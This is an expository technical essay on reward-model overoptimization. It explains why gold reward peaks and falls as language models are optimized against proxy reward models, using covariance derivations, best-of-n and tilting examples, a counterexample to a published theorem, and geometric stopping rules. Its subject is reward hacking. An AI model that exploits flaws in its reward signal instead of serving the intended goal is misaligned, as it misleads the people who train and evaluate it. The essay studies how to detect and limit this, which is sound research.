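# Proxy and gold reward curves as evidence about the direction of reward-model error

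## The rise and fall of gold reward, and what the peak might mean

Developers of language models often improve a model by optimizing a score that stands in for human judgement of its responses. The score usually keeps rising throughout the optimization, but the quality of the responses, on a measure that people trust more, often rises at first, peaks and then declines. Researchers call this decline overoptimization and usually connect it with Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The peak is hard to interpret because it might mean that the optimization went on too long, that the score was too inaccurate, or that the score's errors were concentrated in the kinds of responses that optimization makes more common.

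### Where the score comes from

Reward models are usually trained on preference comparisons, in which a person reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected 64,832 such comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts for *Learning to summarize from human feedback*.

A reward model turns those choices into a score. It is a language model with an added output that gives one number, r(y), for a response y to a given prompt. Training adjusts the scores so that 1/(1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′)))) matches the probability that a person picks y over y′. This formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, so the zero point is arbitrary, and researchers usually shift the scores so that the initial model's responses average zero.

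The proxy reward is the score that a method optimizes. The gold reward is a more trusted score that researchers use to judge the result but do not optimize directly. It can come from human judgement, the answer key to a mathematics test, or a larger reward model.

### How optimization changes the responses

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. For a language model, the actions are responses. The base policy is the language model before any optimization against the proxy, and its average gold reward is the baseline.

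KL divergence measures how far an optimized policy has moved from the base policy. It is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over responses sampled from the optimized policy, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. If the optimized policy stops giving responses that made up half of the base policy's probability, and doubles the probability of every other response, the KL divergence is log 2, or about 0.69 nats.

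Best-of-n is the simplest way to optimize against a proxy reward. It draws n responses from the base policy and returns the one with the highest proxy reward, without changing the model's weights. Its KL divergence from the base policy is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 nats for 1,000 samples and 10 nats for 60,000.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the model's weights. The model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes the better-scoring responses more probable while limiting how far the policy moves in one step. Developers commonly subtract a KL penalty, weighted by β, to discourage drifting from the base policy. The ideal solution to this penalized problem is exponential tilting, which multiplies the base probability of each response by exp(r(y)/β) and then rescales the results so that they sum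 to one. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can compute this distribution exactly for a language model, because the rescaling requires a sum over every possible response.

Direct alignment methods train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, raising the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The best known is DPO (direct preference optimization), and others include IPO and SLiC. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites earlier work that found the same inverted U with these methods.

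### The curve

On a graph of average reward against the amount of optimization, the proxy and gold curves rise from the same baseline. The gold curve rises more slowly, flattens, peaks and then falls while the proxy curve keeps rising.

Stiennon and colleagues plotted an early version of this curve, with human judgment as the gold measure. They used PPO with a range of KL penalties to train summarization policies at different distances from the base policy, and asked labelers to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. Further optimization made them worse even as the reward model predicted improvement, and for the most heavily optimized policies its predictions were anti-correlated with the labelers' preferences. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports a recent case with an answer key as the gold measure, in which best-of-n accuracy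 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rises and then falls as n grows.

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* distinguishes overoptimization from ordinary overfitting. An overfitted model scores well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task, using the same measure. An overoptimized model does earn more proxy reward, even on new prompts, but proxy reward no longer tracks what people wanted.

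Gold reward can also follow a path without a peak. Khalaf and colleagues prove, for best-of-n and a wider family of methods, that average gold reward changes direction at most once. They call the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it allows four shapes: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, a fall and then a rise, and decline from the start. An imperfect proxy can produce any of them, so a peak gives some information about the imperfection.

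### Why a reward model often stands in for people

A gold curve takes a great many judgements because each point is an average over many responses and neighbouring points differ only slightly. Comparing several proxies requires a separate curve for each. Stiennon and colleagues needed thousands of hours of labelers' time for the training comparisons alone.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense with a synthetic set-up that later studies copied. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard, and it labelled the better response in each of 100,000 pairs generated by the base policy. They then trained smaller proxies, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, optimized against a proxy alone, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model. Aouad and colleagues used the same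 set-up in 2026 with a gold model of 70 billion parameters.

Using a model to supply the gold reward is cheap, and it lets the experimenter look up the gold reward of any response and see exactly where a proxy goes wrong. The experimenter also controls how many comparisons the proxy gets and how noisy they are. But "gold" then means agreement with a particular model, which has errors of its own.

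### A grader who over-rewards length

Readers of such a curve can easily confuse the amount of optimization, the size of the proxy's error and the direction of that error. To distinguish them, suppose a student writes several drafts of an essay, a teaching assistant grades them, and the student hands in the draft with the highest grade. Only the professor's mark counts in the end. The assistant's grade is the proxy reward, the professor's mark is the gold reward, and the student is carrying out best-of-n.

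Most of the student's drafts are short. The professor likes six pages best and marks down padding. One assistant agrees with the professor up to six pages and is too generous beyond that. A second is too generous on the same drafts, but by half as much. A third errs on those drafts by the same amount as the first, but is too severe instead of too generous.

| Draft | Share of drafts | Professor | Generous to length | Generous, errors halved | Severe on length |
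|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 pages | 40% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 pages | 30% | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| 6 pages | 20% | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 8 pages | 8% | 13 | 17 | 15 | 9 |
| 10 pages | 2% | 10 | 18 | 14 | 2 |

The professor's average mark for the essay handed in then depends on the number of drafts and on who graded them.

| Drafts written | Generous to length | Generous, errors halved | Severe on length |
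|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.3 | 12.3 | 12.3 |
| 2 | 13.4 | 13.5 | 13.4 |
| 5 | 13.9 | 14.9 | 14.9 |
| 20 | 12.4 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| 100 | 10.4 | 16.0 | 16.0 |

With the generous assistant, the mark peaks at about five drafts. Up to that point, choosing the draft with the highest grade mostly means choosing a four- or six-page essay over a two-page one. A hundred drafts almost always include a padded essay of eight or ten pages, and it gets the highest grade.

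The amount of optimization here is the number of drafts. In experiments, researchers measure it by the number of samples, the number of training steps, the gain in proxy reward or, most often, the KL divergence. None of these measures is comparable across all methods. Gao and colleagues found that PPO uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a comparable gain, so equal KL does not mean equal optimization across methods. KL was chosen largely out of habit. In replies under *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, a LessWrong post about the study, the main reason given for using KL was that earlier work had used it.

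The size of error is how far, or how often, the proxy disagrees with gold on a fixed set of responses. The generous and the severe assistant are each wrong by an average of 0.48 marks per draft. The severe one ranks slightly more randomly drawn pairs the wrong way round, 6.4% against 5.5%, yet only the generous one produces a peak. The standard test of reward models is a similar count, called accuracy, which Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) define in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* as the share of response pairs that a reward model ranks correctly. They warn that this figure can mislead if the pairs differ much from the responses that the policy writes during training.

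The direction of error is how the errors vary with gold reward among the responses that optimization favours. The generous assistant's errors lift padded essays above better ones at the top of the grade list. The severe assistant's errors push down essays that the student should not hand in anyway. An error can also be large and have no direction, as when an assistant adds four marks to every essay. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a constant offset like this leaves the ranking intact, so it cannot cause systematic harm under best-of-n. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove for a simplified model of training that some errors even speed up the rise of gold reward. One example is a score that is too low for a mediocre response on which the policy would otherwise get stuck.

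Stiennon and colleagues found evidence of length bias in reward models. They had people edit summaries to improve them, then looked at the edits that also made the summary shorter. Human judges preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, while the larger reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time. In *Lecture 9* of his course, Lambert calls length the easiest surface feature to over-optimize. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes the same bias in policies trained with reinforcement learning and with DPO.

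### Competing readings of the peak

The most familiar explanation for the fall in gold reward is too much optimization. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) states that overoptimization happens when optimization pressure increases too much, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise warns against optimizing a policy "too aggressively". On this view, the peak marks how much optimization is safe, and the remedy is to stop earlier or keep the policy closer to the base model.

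Another account attributes the peak to the quality of the proxy. Aouad and colleagues think it natural that a reward model trained on fewer comparisons is more open to overoptimization, and they argue that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. On this account, the peak means that the proxy was too inaccurate for how it was used, and the remedy is more data or a better reward model.

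The last account, from Wahi, concerns the direction of the error. It holds that what matters is how the error relates to the behaviours that optimization favours, and that neither distance from the base policy nor the mere presence of error is decisive. On this view, a peak would show that, past some point, responses with higher proxy reward tend to have lower gold reward. The remedy is to find those responses and correct their scores, even if this hardly changes the proxy's average error.

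The student's essays fit all of these explanations, since the decline can be avoided by writing five drafts instead of a hundred, halving the assistant's errors, or reversing their sign. Which one causes the peak depends on what is held fixed. If the assistant is fixed, only the number of drafts can be the cause, whereas fixing the number of drafts at a hundred leaves only the assistant. Lambert considers it an open question which types of error in the training process lead to these failures.

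However, each account predicts something the others do not, so each needs its own comparison. A single curve cannot show that the amount of optimization explains the peak, because it varies only that amount for one proxy, and any cause of the decline would take effect at some amount. Testing this claim requires optimizing against several proxies with different errors, using the same method for each. If gold reward peaks at about the same KL divergence for all of them, the amount of optimization explains the peak.

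A test of error size keeps the method and amount of optimization fixed and scales the errors up or down without rearranging them, as with the assistant whose errors were halved. The account gains support if larger errors lead to an earlier or lower peak, and more support if proxies with equally large errors peak at the same point regardless of the pattern of those errors. Adding preference data is a weaker test because a reward model trained on more comparisons may make errors that are both smaller and in different places.

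To test direction, the comparison holds the amount and size of the errors fixed and changes only which responses they favour, as between the generous and the severe assistant. If one arrangement gives a peak and another gives steady improvement, neither amount nor size can account for the difference. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect such pairs. It proves that a small enough average error on test data guarantees a good policy in the worst case, but that at any fixed level of error, the optimized policy can still do badly under some realistic data distributions. The comparison also needs responses from the optimized policy, because Lamparth and colleagues show that scores on a fixed audit set cannot distinguish a correction that removes a bias from one that moves it to another feature.

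## The condition under which gold reward stops rising

Further optimization raises gold reward as long as, among the policy's current responses, higher proxy reward tends to go with higher gold reward. Covariance measures this tendency. It is the average, over those responses, of the proxy reward's deviation from its mean multiplied by the gold reward's deviation from its mean. Gold reward peaks when the covariance falls from positive to zero.

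### Deriving the condition

The derivation is simplest for exponential tilting. Let b = 1/β be the strength of the tilt, so that b = 0 gives the base policy and a larger b means more optimization. For a single prompt, a response y with base probability p₀(y) then has the new probability

p_b(y) = p₀(y) · exp(b · r(y)) / Z(b),

where Z(b) is the rescaling sum.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves that no other policy does better than p_b on the penalized objective. For any policy μ, its average proxy reward minus 1/b times its KL divergence from the base policy equals log Z(b)/b minus 1/b times its KL divergence from p_b. Only the last term depends on μ, and it is zero only when μ is p_b.

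As b increases, the logarithm of p_b(y) changes at the rate r(y) minus the current average of r, so responses with above-average proxy reward gain probability and the rest lose it. The slope of average gold reward is the sum, over all responses, of each response's rate of change in probability times its gold reward g(y). The other slopes follow in the same way.

| Quantity | Slope as b increases |
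|---|---|
| Average gold reward | Cov(g, r) |
| Average proxy reward | Var(r) |
| KL divergence from the base policy | b · Var(r) |

The variance Var(r) is the covariance of r with itself. The KL divergence equals b times the average proxy reward, minus log Z(b). The slope of the first term in b is the average proxy reward plus b · Var(r), and the slope of log Z(b) is the average proxy reward, so the slope of the KL divergence is b · Var(r).

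The covariance and variance are computed under the current policy, p_b. A variance cannot be negative, so proxy reward and KL divergence never fall as b grows. The covariance can start positive and turn negative, because the policy's responses change with b.

Dividing the slopes gives the slope of gold reward plotted against proxy reward, Cov(g, r)/Var(r), or against KL divergence, Cov(g, r)/(b · Var(r)). Both reach zero at the same policy, so switching between these axes cannot create or remove a peak. Experiments average over many prompts, which makes the slope the average of the covariances within each prompt. When the average curve peaks, gold reward may be well past its peak on some prompts and still rising on others.

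PPO does not follow the tilted path exactly. Khalaf and colleagues give an expression for the slope of gold reward that applies to any method with one adjustable parameter. It amounts to the covariance between gold reward and the rate at which the method is raising each response's log probability. Whether gold reward keeps rising therefore depends on the gold reward of the responses that the method is currently making more common. Under exponential tilting, these are the responses with above-average proxy reward.

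### Where the error enters

Write the error as e = r − g, with both rewards on the same scale. Then Cov(g, r) = Var(r) − Cov(e, r), and the slope of gold against proxy becomes

1 − Cov(e, r)/Var(r).

The fraction on the right is the share of the marginal proxy gain that is error. It equals one at the peak of the gold reward. Beyond the peak, the average error grows faster than the proxy reward.

The average error can start to grow well before gold reward stops rising. Gaikwad (2025) derives the same covariance identity in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* and shows that proxy minus gold increases whenever Cov(e, r) is positive. Gold falls only when Cov(e, r) exceeds Var(r), a stronger condition, so a widening gap between the two curves is no sign that gold reward has started to decline.

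The covariance can also be written as Cov(g, r) = Var(g) + Cov(g, e), which shows more about the direction of the error. With a perfect proxy, only the first term would remain. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) likewise finds that a small tilt on the true reward increases it by about b times its variance. For gold reward to stop rising, the second term has to cancel the first, so the errors must be high where gold reward is low, strongly enough to offset all the variance in gold. An error independent of gold has no covariance with it, so it cannot cancel the first term under exponential tilting.

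At a peak, the errors must vary at least as much as gold reward does among the current responses, because the magnitude of a covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations. Errors can exceed this minimum without causing a peak, and even small errors can meet it if the policy has narrowed to responses with nearly equal gold reward.

*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a related derivative that separates the size of the error from its direction more directly. It holds the tilt strength b fixed and moves the score from the true reward to the fitted one, as g + t · e with t going from 0 to 1. Gold reward then changes at the rate b · Cov(g, e) under the corresponding policy, so scaling up the errors lowers gold reward only while their covariance with gold is negative. The paper bounds this covariance in terms of the prediction error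 and how far the tilt has shifted the distribution. A small enough prediction error therefore limits how much gold reward can fall, though gold reward need not fall when the error is large.

Wahi shows that a constant offset is harmless under best-of-n. It is also harmless under exponential tilting, because it multiplies every numerator and Z(b) by the same factor, which cancels, and it leaves every covariance unchanged. It can still make a proxy look very inaccurate, because the average difference between proxy and gold includes the full offset.

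### A peak from three responses

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives a small example in which the base policy has three possible responses to a prompt. Gold reward is the probability that a response is acceptable. The proxy is 60% gold reward and 40% a spurious feature that is strongest in the third response.

| Response | Base probability | Gold | Proxy | Error |
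|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| Second | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.48 | −0.12 |
| Third | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.64 | +0.24 |

Gans points out that proxy and gold reward have a positive covariance under the base policy, because the third response is rare and the proxy ranks the other two correctly. But as the KL penalty approaches zero, the policy comes to give only the third response, and gold reward falls from 0.743 to 0.4.

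The covariance formula describes what happens in between. At the start, Cov(g, r) is 0.0097 and Var(r) is 0.0050, so gold rises almost twice as fast as proxy. The proxy understates how much better the first response is than the second, so the average error falls as the policy shifts from the second to the first. The error starts to rise at about b = 24. Gold reward peaks at about b = 29, with an average of 0.862 and a KL divergence of 0.60 nats. By then the policy gives the first response 92% of the time, the second 2% and the third 7%. At the peak, the gain from giving the second response less often exactly offsets the loss from giving the third more often.

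Gold reward does not drop below the baseline until about b = 121, so a policy can be far past its peak and still be better than the base policy. *Steered Not Stirred* gives the condition for this drop. The total change in gold reward since the base policy equals the covariance, under the base policy, between gold reward and the factor by which each response's probability has changed, so gold reward is below the baseline when that covariance is negative.

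Best-of-n follows a similar curve. It returns the second response only if all n samples are the second response, which has probability 0.49ⁿ. It returns the third unless every sample is one of the other two, so the third has probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ. The first response takes the rest, and average gold reward is

0.4 + 0.5 · 0.98ⁿ − 0.3 · 0.49ⁿ.

The last term is the loss from sometimes returning the second response, and it roughly halves with each extra sample. The middle term shrinks by only 2% per sample, but it keeps shrinking after the last term is close to zero. Gold reward peaks near 0.844 at n = 4 and is below the baseline from n = 19.

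Suppose the third response is excellent, with a gold reward of 0.95 instead of 0.40. Its error grows in absolute size, from 0.24 to 0.31, but changes sign. The last column of the table shows the result.

| Samples | Proxy | Gold, third response worth 0.40 | Gold, third response worth 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0.754 |
| 2 | 0.587 | 0.808 | 0.830 |
| 4 | 0.613 | 0.844 | 0.887 |
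| 19 | 0.626 | 0.741 | 0.916 |
| 100 | 0.637 | 0.466 | 0.943 |

Gold reward now rises toward 0.95 without peaking. Both versions use the same base policy and proxy, so at any given n the policy returns each response as often in one version as in the other, and the KL divergence is the same. The average absolute error under the base policy is also almost the same, 0.201 before and 0.202 after.

The size of the errors does not explain the difference between the two versions, even after allowing for the fact that all three errors are now negative and part of them is therefore a harmless offset. With the average error removed, the standard deviation of the errors is 0.100 in the original version and 0.081 in the altered one. But if gold is a score without an upper limit, the third response can be worth 1.28, which brings the standard deviation back to 0.100, and gold reward still rises at every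 step.

The versions do differ in how often the proxy misranks pairs of different responses: 7.5% of the time in the original and never in the altered versions. Gold reward can decline only if the proxy misranks some pairs, because a proxy that orders every pair correctly can only select better responses as n grows. But misranking does not always cause a decline, as the example of the assistant who was too severe on long essays showed.

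### The condition for best-of-n

Best-of-n depends only on how the proxy ranks responses, so the natural variable is the proxy percentile u, the share of the base policy's responses that score lower. When scores have no ties, the percentile of the response that best-of-n returns has density n · uⁿ⁻¹, which equals n · exp((n − 1) · log u). Best-of-n is therefore an exponential tilt of the base policy, with log u as the score and n − 1 as the strength. The derivation above applies, so gold reward stops rising when its covariance with log u, under the best-of-n distribution, reaches zero.

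Khalaf and colleagues express this threshold as an equation in which the integral of g(u) · (1 + n · log u) · uⁿ⁻¹ over all percentiles u equals zero. They also analyze soft best-of-n, which draws n samples and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λu). At λ = 0 this returns an ordinary sample from the base policy, and at very large λ it becomes best-of-n.

For soft best-of-n, their threshold is zero covariance between gold reward and u. They write it as a covariance under the overall distribution of returned responses, which cannot be right for small n, because with a single sample λ has no effect but that covariance is usually not zero. The correct quantity is the covariance within each pool of n samples, averaged over pools, and their algorithm does compare each chosen sample with the average of its own pool.

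The algorithm, HedgeTune, solves these equations numerically to find the best n or λ. It needs gold scores for a sample of responses because the proxy scores are enough to determine Var(r) and the KL divergence but contain no information about the covariance with gold.

### How many times gold reward can turn

In their "Inevitability of Reward Hacking" theorem, Khalaf and colleagues state that the gold reward curve changes direction at most once if gold reward is bounded and non-negative. A corollary predicts which of the four shapes the curve will have, based on how gold reward changes at the two ends of the proxy's ranking.

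| Gold at the lowest percentiles | Gold at the highest percentiles | Predicted curve |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | Steady improvement |
| Rising | Falling | Rise, then fall |
| Falling | Rising | Fall, then rise |
| Falling | Falling | Decline from the start |

At least three of these shapes occur in practice. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports best-of-n curves for 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using up to 32 responses per prompt. Many of the curves rose throughout. Only one pairing of reward model and task, Eurus-RM-7B on a set of programming problems, had a statistically clear rise and fall. Its accuracy peaked at two samples and had dropped by 5.9 percentage points at 32. On the same problems, three other reward models made the results worse from the first extra sample, with losses of 7.6 to 17.1 points.

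As a general statement, however, the theorem is false. Suppose gold reward is 1 for responses between the 80th and 90th proxy percentiles and for those above the 99.9th, and 0 for all others. Average gold reward under best-of-n is then

(0.9ⁿ − 0.8ⁿ) + (1 − 0.999ⁿ).

The gold reward curve starts at 0.101, rises to 0.276 at n = 7, drops to 0.053 near n = 45, and then climbs again, reaching 0.63 at n = 1,000. It changes direction twice, even though this gold reward satisfies every assumption of the theorem.

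The proof by Khalaf and colleagues has a mistake in one step. They write the slope as an average of gold reward times the factor 1/n + log u, which is negative at low percentiles and positive at high ones. They then apply a theorem of Karlin's, under which such an average, as n varies, changes sign no more often than the function being averaged. The theorem requires that function to stay fixed, but the factor 1/n + log u changes with n. Karlin's theorem also preserves the order of the signs, so if the step were valid, the slope could only go from negative to positive. Gold reward could then never rise and later fall, which is the pattern their result is named after.

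Gui and colleagues give the missing condition, which depends on the profile of average gold reward at each proxy percentile, from lowest to highest. The best-of-n curve can change direction no more often than this profile, so if the profile changes direction at most once, the curve does too. The counterexample's profile changes direction twice, because it jumps up at 0.8, down at 0.9 and up again at 0.999.

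Their proof starts from the value of one more sample. An extra sample changes the outcome only if it beats the best so far. For any percentile u, the chance that the best of n samples lies below u and the next one above it is uⁿ(1 − u). The change in gold reward is therefore the sum of all the rises in the profile minus all the falls, each weighted by uⁿ(1 − u) at its own percentile. For the counterexample this gives

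0.2 · 0.8ⁿ − 0.1 · 0.9ⁿ + 0.001 · 0.999ⁿ.

The first term is largest for small n, the second from n = 7, and the third from about n = 45. The third stage cannot occur if the profile only rises up to some percentile and only falls after it. Each extra sample shifts weight from the rising part to the falling part, so once an extra sample lowers gold reward, all later ones do too. The same condition rules out a third stage under exponential tilting, with gold reward averaged at each proxy score.

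Stopping at the first decline works when the profile has a single peak, because the first n at which another sample fails to help is then the best n overall. In the counterexample, the same rule stops at seven samples and misses a much higher reward at a thousand. The counterexample is artificial, but Gui and colleagues describe a realistic way for the reward curve to turn several times: averaging over easy prompts, whose profiles peak at low percentiles, and hard prompts, whose profiles peak at high ones. They also prove that a change confined to the top fraction δ of the ranking has little effect until n is around 1/δ. A curve that is still rising at 32 samples is therefore not guaranteed to keep rising up to a thousand.

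The formula for the extra sample also corrects the corollary. Going from one sample to two changes gold reward by twice the covariance between gold reward and proxy percentile under the base policy, which depends on gold reward across all percentiles. The slope at the lowest percentiles would determine how the curve starts only if n could start near zero. If gold reward rises over the lowest 1% of proxy percentiles and falls over the other 99%, the corollary predicts a rise and then a fall, but gold reward under best-of-n falls from the first extra sample.

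### Errors confined to a few responses

Khalaf and colleagues tested what happens when a proxy is wrong only at the top of its ranking. They generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt with Pythia-1.4B, a small open language model, and scored them with a reward model of the same size. They constructed a gold reward that equalled the proxy for most responses but, among the highest-scoring ones, fell linearly as the proxy rose. By changing the size of this top group, they controlled where the proxy began to diverge from the gold reward.

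Gold reward rose and then collapsed under best-of-n. With only the top 5% of responses inverted, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ achieved about 10% more gold reward than plain best-of-n from around 50 samples onward. Such a small group matters because best-of-n is likely to return a response from it, with a probability above one half at 14 samples and 92% at 50.

The experiment shows that a proxy can be exactly right on 95% of responses and still produce a peak in gold reward. It does not separate the effect of the error's direction from the effect of its size, because enlarging the inverted group also adds error. The experimenters also did not test a proxy that was equally wrong about the top group but in a harmless direction, as in the altered three-response example.

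They also ran a more realistic version, with proxies of 44 million parameters trained on preference labels from a larger reward model. In some runs, 25% of the labels were noise. Where gold reward peaked and then declined, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ reached the peak value without the decline. They note that if a proxy is at odds with gold throughout, the best setting is λ = 0, which means not using the proxy.

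In a calculation with five possible responses, Wahi compares two proxies whose largest errors are the same size but fall on different responses. The base policy's average gold reward is 0.3085.

| Response | Base probability | Gold | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
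| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates the rarest response by 0.9, and proxy B overrates the most common response by the same amount. Under proxy A, gold reward peaks at about 0.67 with exponential tilting and 0.68 with best-of-n, then falls. Under proxy B, both methods lower gold reward from the start.

The difference arises because the covariance under the base policy is positive for proxy A and negative for proxy B. Proxy A's bad errors are on rare responses, so they have little effect until optimization makes those responses common. Proxy A, which produces the peak, is also much more accurate than proxy B, with an average absolute error of 0.05 against 0.46. A peak requires a proxy good enough on the base policy's usual responses to raise gold reward at first, so it is not a sign of an especially bad proxy.

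### Why distance cannot rank vulnerability

Under exponential tilting, KL divergence grows at the rate b · Var(r), which does not depend on gold reward. The base policy and the proxy therefore determine the KL divergence at every step. The two versions of the three-response example have the same KL divergence from the base policy at every n, but gold reward peaks in only one of them. So no single KL divergence can mark where gold reward stops rising for all proxies.

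Distance also fails as a way to compare methods, because a method that can move further from the base policy is not necessarily more exposed to the proxy's errors. Wahi gives a counterexample with three equally likely responses, all with a gold reward of 0, where the proxy gives the second response 1 and the others 0. One method can stay at the base policy or move to probabilities of 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15, which lowers the second response's probability at a KL divergence of 0.280 nats. Another can stay or move to 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27, which raises the second response's probability at a KL divergence of 0.013 nats.

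The shorter move raises the average overestimate from 0.33 to 0.40 because it makes the overrated response more common. The longer move lowers it to 0.15. The gap between proxy and gold reward therefore need not grow with distance. Gold reward is constant in this example, so the example does not show that gold reward falls.

Wahi shows that if the errors all lie within an interval of width M, KL divergence limits how far the average error can move from its value under the base policy to at most M · √(KL/2). This holds for any method, provided that KL is measured between the actual distributions of responses. At 0.08 nats, the limit is a fifth of M. At 2 nats it equals M, and the average error could not change by more than that anyway. Best-of-n with a thousand samples reaches about 6 nats, so the limit does not constrain it.

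## Measuring direction by angle and by correlation

The covariance between proxy and gold reward varies along the path, so its starting value does not predict a later peak. Researchers have proposed two fixed measures of how well a proxy agrees with gold reward: the angle between the two rewards and their correlation under the base policy.

### Rewards as directions

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) define the angle for multi-step decision problems, such as a robot crossing a grid. In each state, the agent takes an action, receives a reward and moves to another state. A reward received after t steps is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below one. A policy's expected return is the average of its total discounted reward.

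A policy's occupancy measure lists how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted at the same rate as in the return. The expected return is the sum of each entry multiplied by its reward. Expected return is therefore linear in the occupancy measure, so for any reward function, a policy whose occupancy measure is halfway between those of two others earns the average of their expected returns.

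The possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a flat-sided shape whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. With two states and two actions, it is a polygon. Return is linear in the occupancy measure, so each reward has a direction across the polytope in which return rises fastest. The projected angle θ is the angle between the directions of the proxy and gold rewards. At θ = 0 the two rewards rank all policies identically. Rescaling a reward or adding a constant to it leaves θ unchanged.

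### Why the path turns away from gold

Suppose an algorithm follows steepest ascent, always moving in the direction that raises proxy reward fastest. It starts inside the polytope, where every action has positive probability, and moves parallel to the proxy's direction. Each unit of distance then changes gold reward in proportion to cos θ, so gold reward rises if θ is below 90 degrees.

Eventually the probability of some action reaches zero, and the path meets a boundary of the polytope. It then has to turn and follow that face in the direction that increases proxy reward fastest. Moving in this new direction can reduce gold reward.

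Let φ be the angle between the proxy's direction and the line perpendicular to the face. Gold reward can fall along the face only if θ is greater than φ. When the proxy points almost straight into the face, φ is small and little of the proxy's direction lies along the face, so even a slight disagreement with gold can outweigh it. Karwowski and colleagues prove that proxy gain per unit of distance never increases along the path, so at the same θ, the risk that gold reward falls tends to be greater on later faces than on earlier ones. Even when θ is greater than φ, gold reward may not fall, because its direction may lie on the side of the proxy toward which the path turns.

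The three-response example from the previous section behaves similarly. For a single prompt, the occupancy measure is the list of response probabilities. At the peak under exponential tilting, the policy gives the second response only 2% of the time, so it has almost reached the edge where that response has probability zero. After that, nearly all further proxy gain comes from replacing the first response with the third, which lowers gold reward. Exponential tilting never reaches the edge, so its path bends gradually instead of turning a sharp corner.

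### How often gold reward dropped

Karwowski and colleagues tested the account on gridworlds with and without a cliff along one side, randomly generated decision problems, and tree-shaped decision problems. In each run they drew two random rewards and mixed them in different proportions to get ten proxies at various angles from the gold reward. They increased the optimization either by shrinking a bonus for random behaviour or by making the policy choose high-value actions more consistently.

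Gold reward ended below its earlier maximum in 19.3% of 30,400 data points. This percentage depends on how the experimenters sampled the rewards. A learned reward model's errors do not come from mixing in a random second reward, so the percentage is not an estimate of how often gold reward peaks and then falls in language models.

The geometry implies that drops are less likely at smaller angles. In a separate set of random decision problems, smaller angles went with smaller drops and later peaks, but the angle accounted for only about 8% of the variation in drop size and 12% of the variation in where the peak occurred. The geometry suggests such weak relationships, since the outcome also depends on which faces the path meets and on which side of the proxy the gold reward lies.

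### A stopping rule and its cost

If the angle is known to be at most θ, the geometry gives a safe place to stop. Consider a step from one policy to the next, and let α be the angle between that step and the proxy's direction. Gold reward may point up to θ further away, so it can fall during the step if α + θ exceeds 90 degrees, which is the same as cos α < sin θ. The rule is therefore to stop at the first step for which

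proxy gain / distance between occupancy measures < sin θ · ‖R‖,

where ‖R‖ is the length, or norm, of the projected proxy reward. Inside the polytope the left side equals ‖R‖. With θ = 30 degrees, the algorithm should stop once the proxy gain per unit of distance falls below half its initial value. (The paper's pseudocode has this inequality the wrong way round, but its theorem and corollary have it right.)

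The rule prevented a drop in every run, but the average loss of gold reward ranged from about 10% in the random decision problems to 44% in the cliff grids. Most runs had no drop to avoid, and in those runs stopping early could only reduce the reward. The losses were smaller when θ was small. Outside an experiment, the developer also has to estimate θ, and the guarantee no longer holds if the estimate is too low.

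The rule uses the angle θ, the proxy gain and the distance travelled. A fixed limit on distance cannot replace it because the safe distance depends on θ. The angle is also not enough by itself, since an early step may be safe and a later one harmful at the same θ. So neither too much optimization nor a badly directed proxy fully explains a peak in these problems.

### Correlation under the base policy

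In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) call a reward an r-correlated proxy if its correlation with gold reward is r > 0 across the states and actions that the base policy visits. The base policy represents the behaviour a designer has in mind when choosing a proxy. They define reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less gold reward than the base policy. Requiring positive correlation excludes rewards that were never reasonable proxies, such as the gold reward with its sign reversed. The definition is narrower than overoptimization because it excludes policies that are past their peak gold reward but still above the base policy.

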